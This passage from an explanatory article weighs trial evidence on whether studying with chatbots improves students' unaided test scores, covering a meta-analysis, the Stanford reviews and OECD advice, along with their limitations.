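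One of their own four estimates measures assisted performance, because students wrote the essays with ChatGPT open. It is close to the average, so it hardly changes the result. A bigger limitation is that the estimates aren't independent, because several trials compared two AI groups with the same control group. The average is therefore less certain than it would be with the same number of independent estimates.

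Most of the 22 estimates come from tutoring chatbots, teacher-led lessons or other special arrangements. The table shows the estimates from studies where students used a general-purpose chatbot with little or no special setup.

| Students and subject | People in trial, all groups | Compared with | Unaided test (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school, mathematics | 839 | Practice without AI | −0.19 |
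| Munich university, Java programming | 275 | Exercise without AI | −0.01 |
| Undergraduates, construction engineering | 95 | Lecture slides | 0.09 |
| German universities, Python (two trials) | 107 and 69 | Practice without AI | 0.25 and 0.42 |
| Medical students, orthopaedics | 110 | Ordinary internet resources | 0.40 |
| Dental students, radiation biology | 77 | Searching the literature | 0.52 |
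| Dental students, operating skills | 187 | Teaching videos alone | 0.67 |

The two largest trials found no gain, and the clear gains come from trials with fewer than 200 people. Publication bias would produce this pattern, and Contractor and Reyes didn't adjust their average for it. The pattern could also come from differences in what the students were learning. A chatbot could do the mathematics and coding exercises for students, as it could for the programmers learning Trio, while the medical and dental students mostly used it to study new material. Both Python trials found gains, which doesn't fit this explanation well, but neither gain was statistically significant on its own.

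Contractor and Reyes similarly attribute the spread to the role AI plays during practice. Losses often come from trials where it could do the practice for the student, and gains from trials where it acted as a coach. Most of the evidence from individual trials fits this explanation, with some exceptions. In Munich, a tutoring chatbot built for the course did no better than plain ChatGPT (−0.07 SD against −0.01). In a Berlin trial with economics texts, students who could use an AI tutor throughout gained 0.34 SD, while those who had to read alone for ten minutes first gained 0.13 SD, a gain that could be due to chance.

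### The Stanford reviews and the OECD

Stanford University's AI Hub for Education selects studies that can support conclusions about cause and effect and compares their findings without calculating an average. Its March 2026 review found 20 such papers among 818. By November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues had found 52 among 1,686, and 42 of the 52 concern tools for students. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, did much of the first screening, and researchers then checked the papers it passed. Most papers in the collection are preprints, so the review is up to date but may miss work that appeared only in journals.

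The evidence on general-purpose chatbots changed between the two reviews. In March it was mostly unfavourable, largely because of the Turkish trial and a small essay-writing study in the United States. The November review adds two American trials in which college students who studied an unfamiliar subject with ChatGPT did better on unaided tests. One is the Middlebury trial, and in the other, 179 students, mostly engineers, studied machine learning for three days. Those who were better at prompting the chatbot and at filtering and checking its answers gained more, but prior knowledge and college grades made no difference. This is mildly encouraging for novices, although engineering students are fairly capable novices.

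Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they have it produce their work, and that neither use helps consistently. They add that the studies don't establish that the kind of use caused the difference.

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes more sharply between general-purpose chatbots and teaching tools in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*. It reports that students with general-purpose chatbots produce better work, but that their advantage disappears, and sometimes reverses, in exams taken without the chatbots. It also reports that tools designed or used for teaching tend to produce lasting gains. It therefore recommends that students develop basic skills without generative AI, then with educational versions, and only then with general-purpose ones.

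The newer trials in the Stanford review make that position harder to defend. In one, 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5, and those given the answer and an explanation immediately scored higher afterwards than those first given encouragement and hints. In another, 241 German pupils learned about as much from a standard chatbot as from versions with added motivational or study-strategy prompts. Walker and colleagues suggest that the substance of the help may matter more than whether the tool is built for education. The OECD's advice is still sensible for schoolchildren who might have a chatbot do their homework, but it is weaker as a general rule about which chatbot teaches better.

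### Who and what the reviews leave out

Adults who study alone are almost absent from these reviews. Contractor and Reyes excluded working professionals and general online participants, and so left out the programmers learning Trio. The Stanford collection is meant for schools, and most of the added studies on students took place at universities. A pooled gain of 0.18 SD therefore describes people who had an assigned text, a fixed time and a test.

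Nearly all the chatbots studied are also old. Most of the trials used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, because a trial can take a year to be published and a review can take longer. Newer models make fewer errors, which should help people who read their explanations, but they are also better at finishing assignments, which makes it easier for learners to have the chatbot do the work. The reviews can't show which change matters more.

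Few of the tests were given more than a week after studying. The longest gap in the Stanford review appears to be 45 days, in a trial with 85 Brazilian business students who prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the others, and scored lower on a surprise test. One trial isn't enough to establish whether gains last, especially since the ChatGPT users studied for much less time. Walker and colleagues say the evidence doesn't yet show whether any AI tool produces long-term gains.

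No review reports how many false beliefs students acquired, because the trials, like the exam records, rarely distinguish false beliefs from gaps in knowledge. An average gain could therefore hide new misconceptions in a subject where the chatbot is often wrong. If researchers asked students how sure they were of each answer, they could count the confident wrong answers, and reviewers could pool those counts as they now pool scores.
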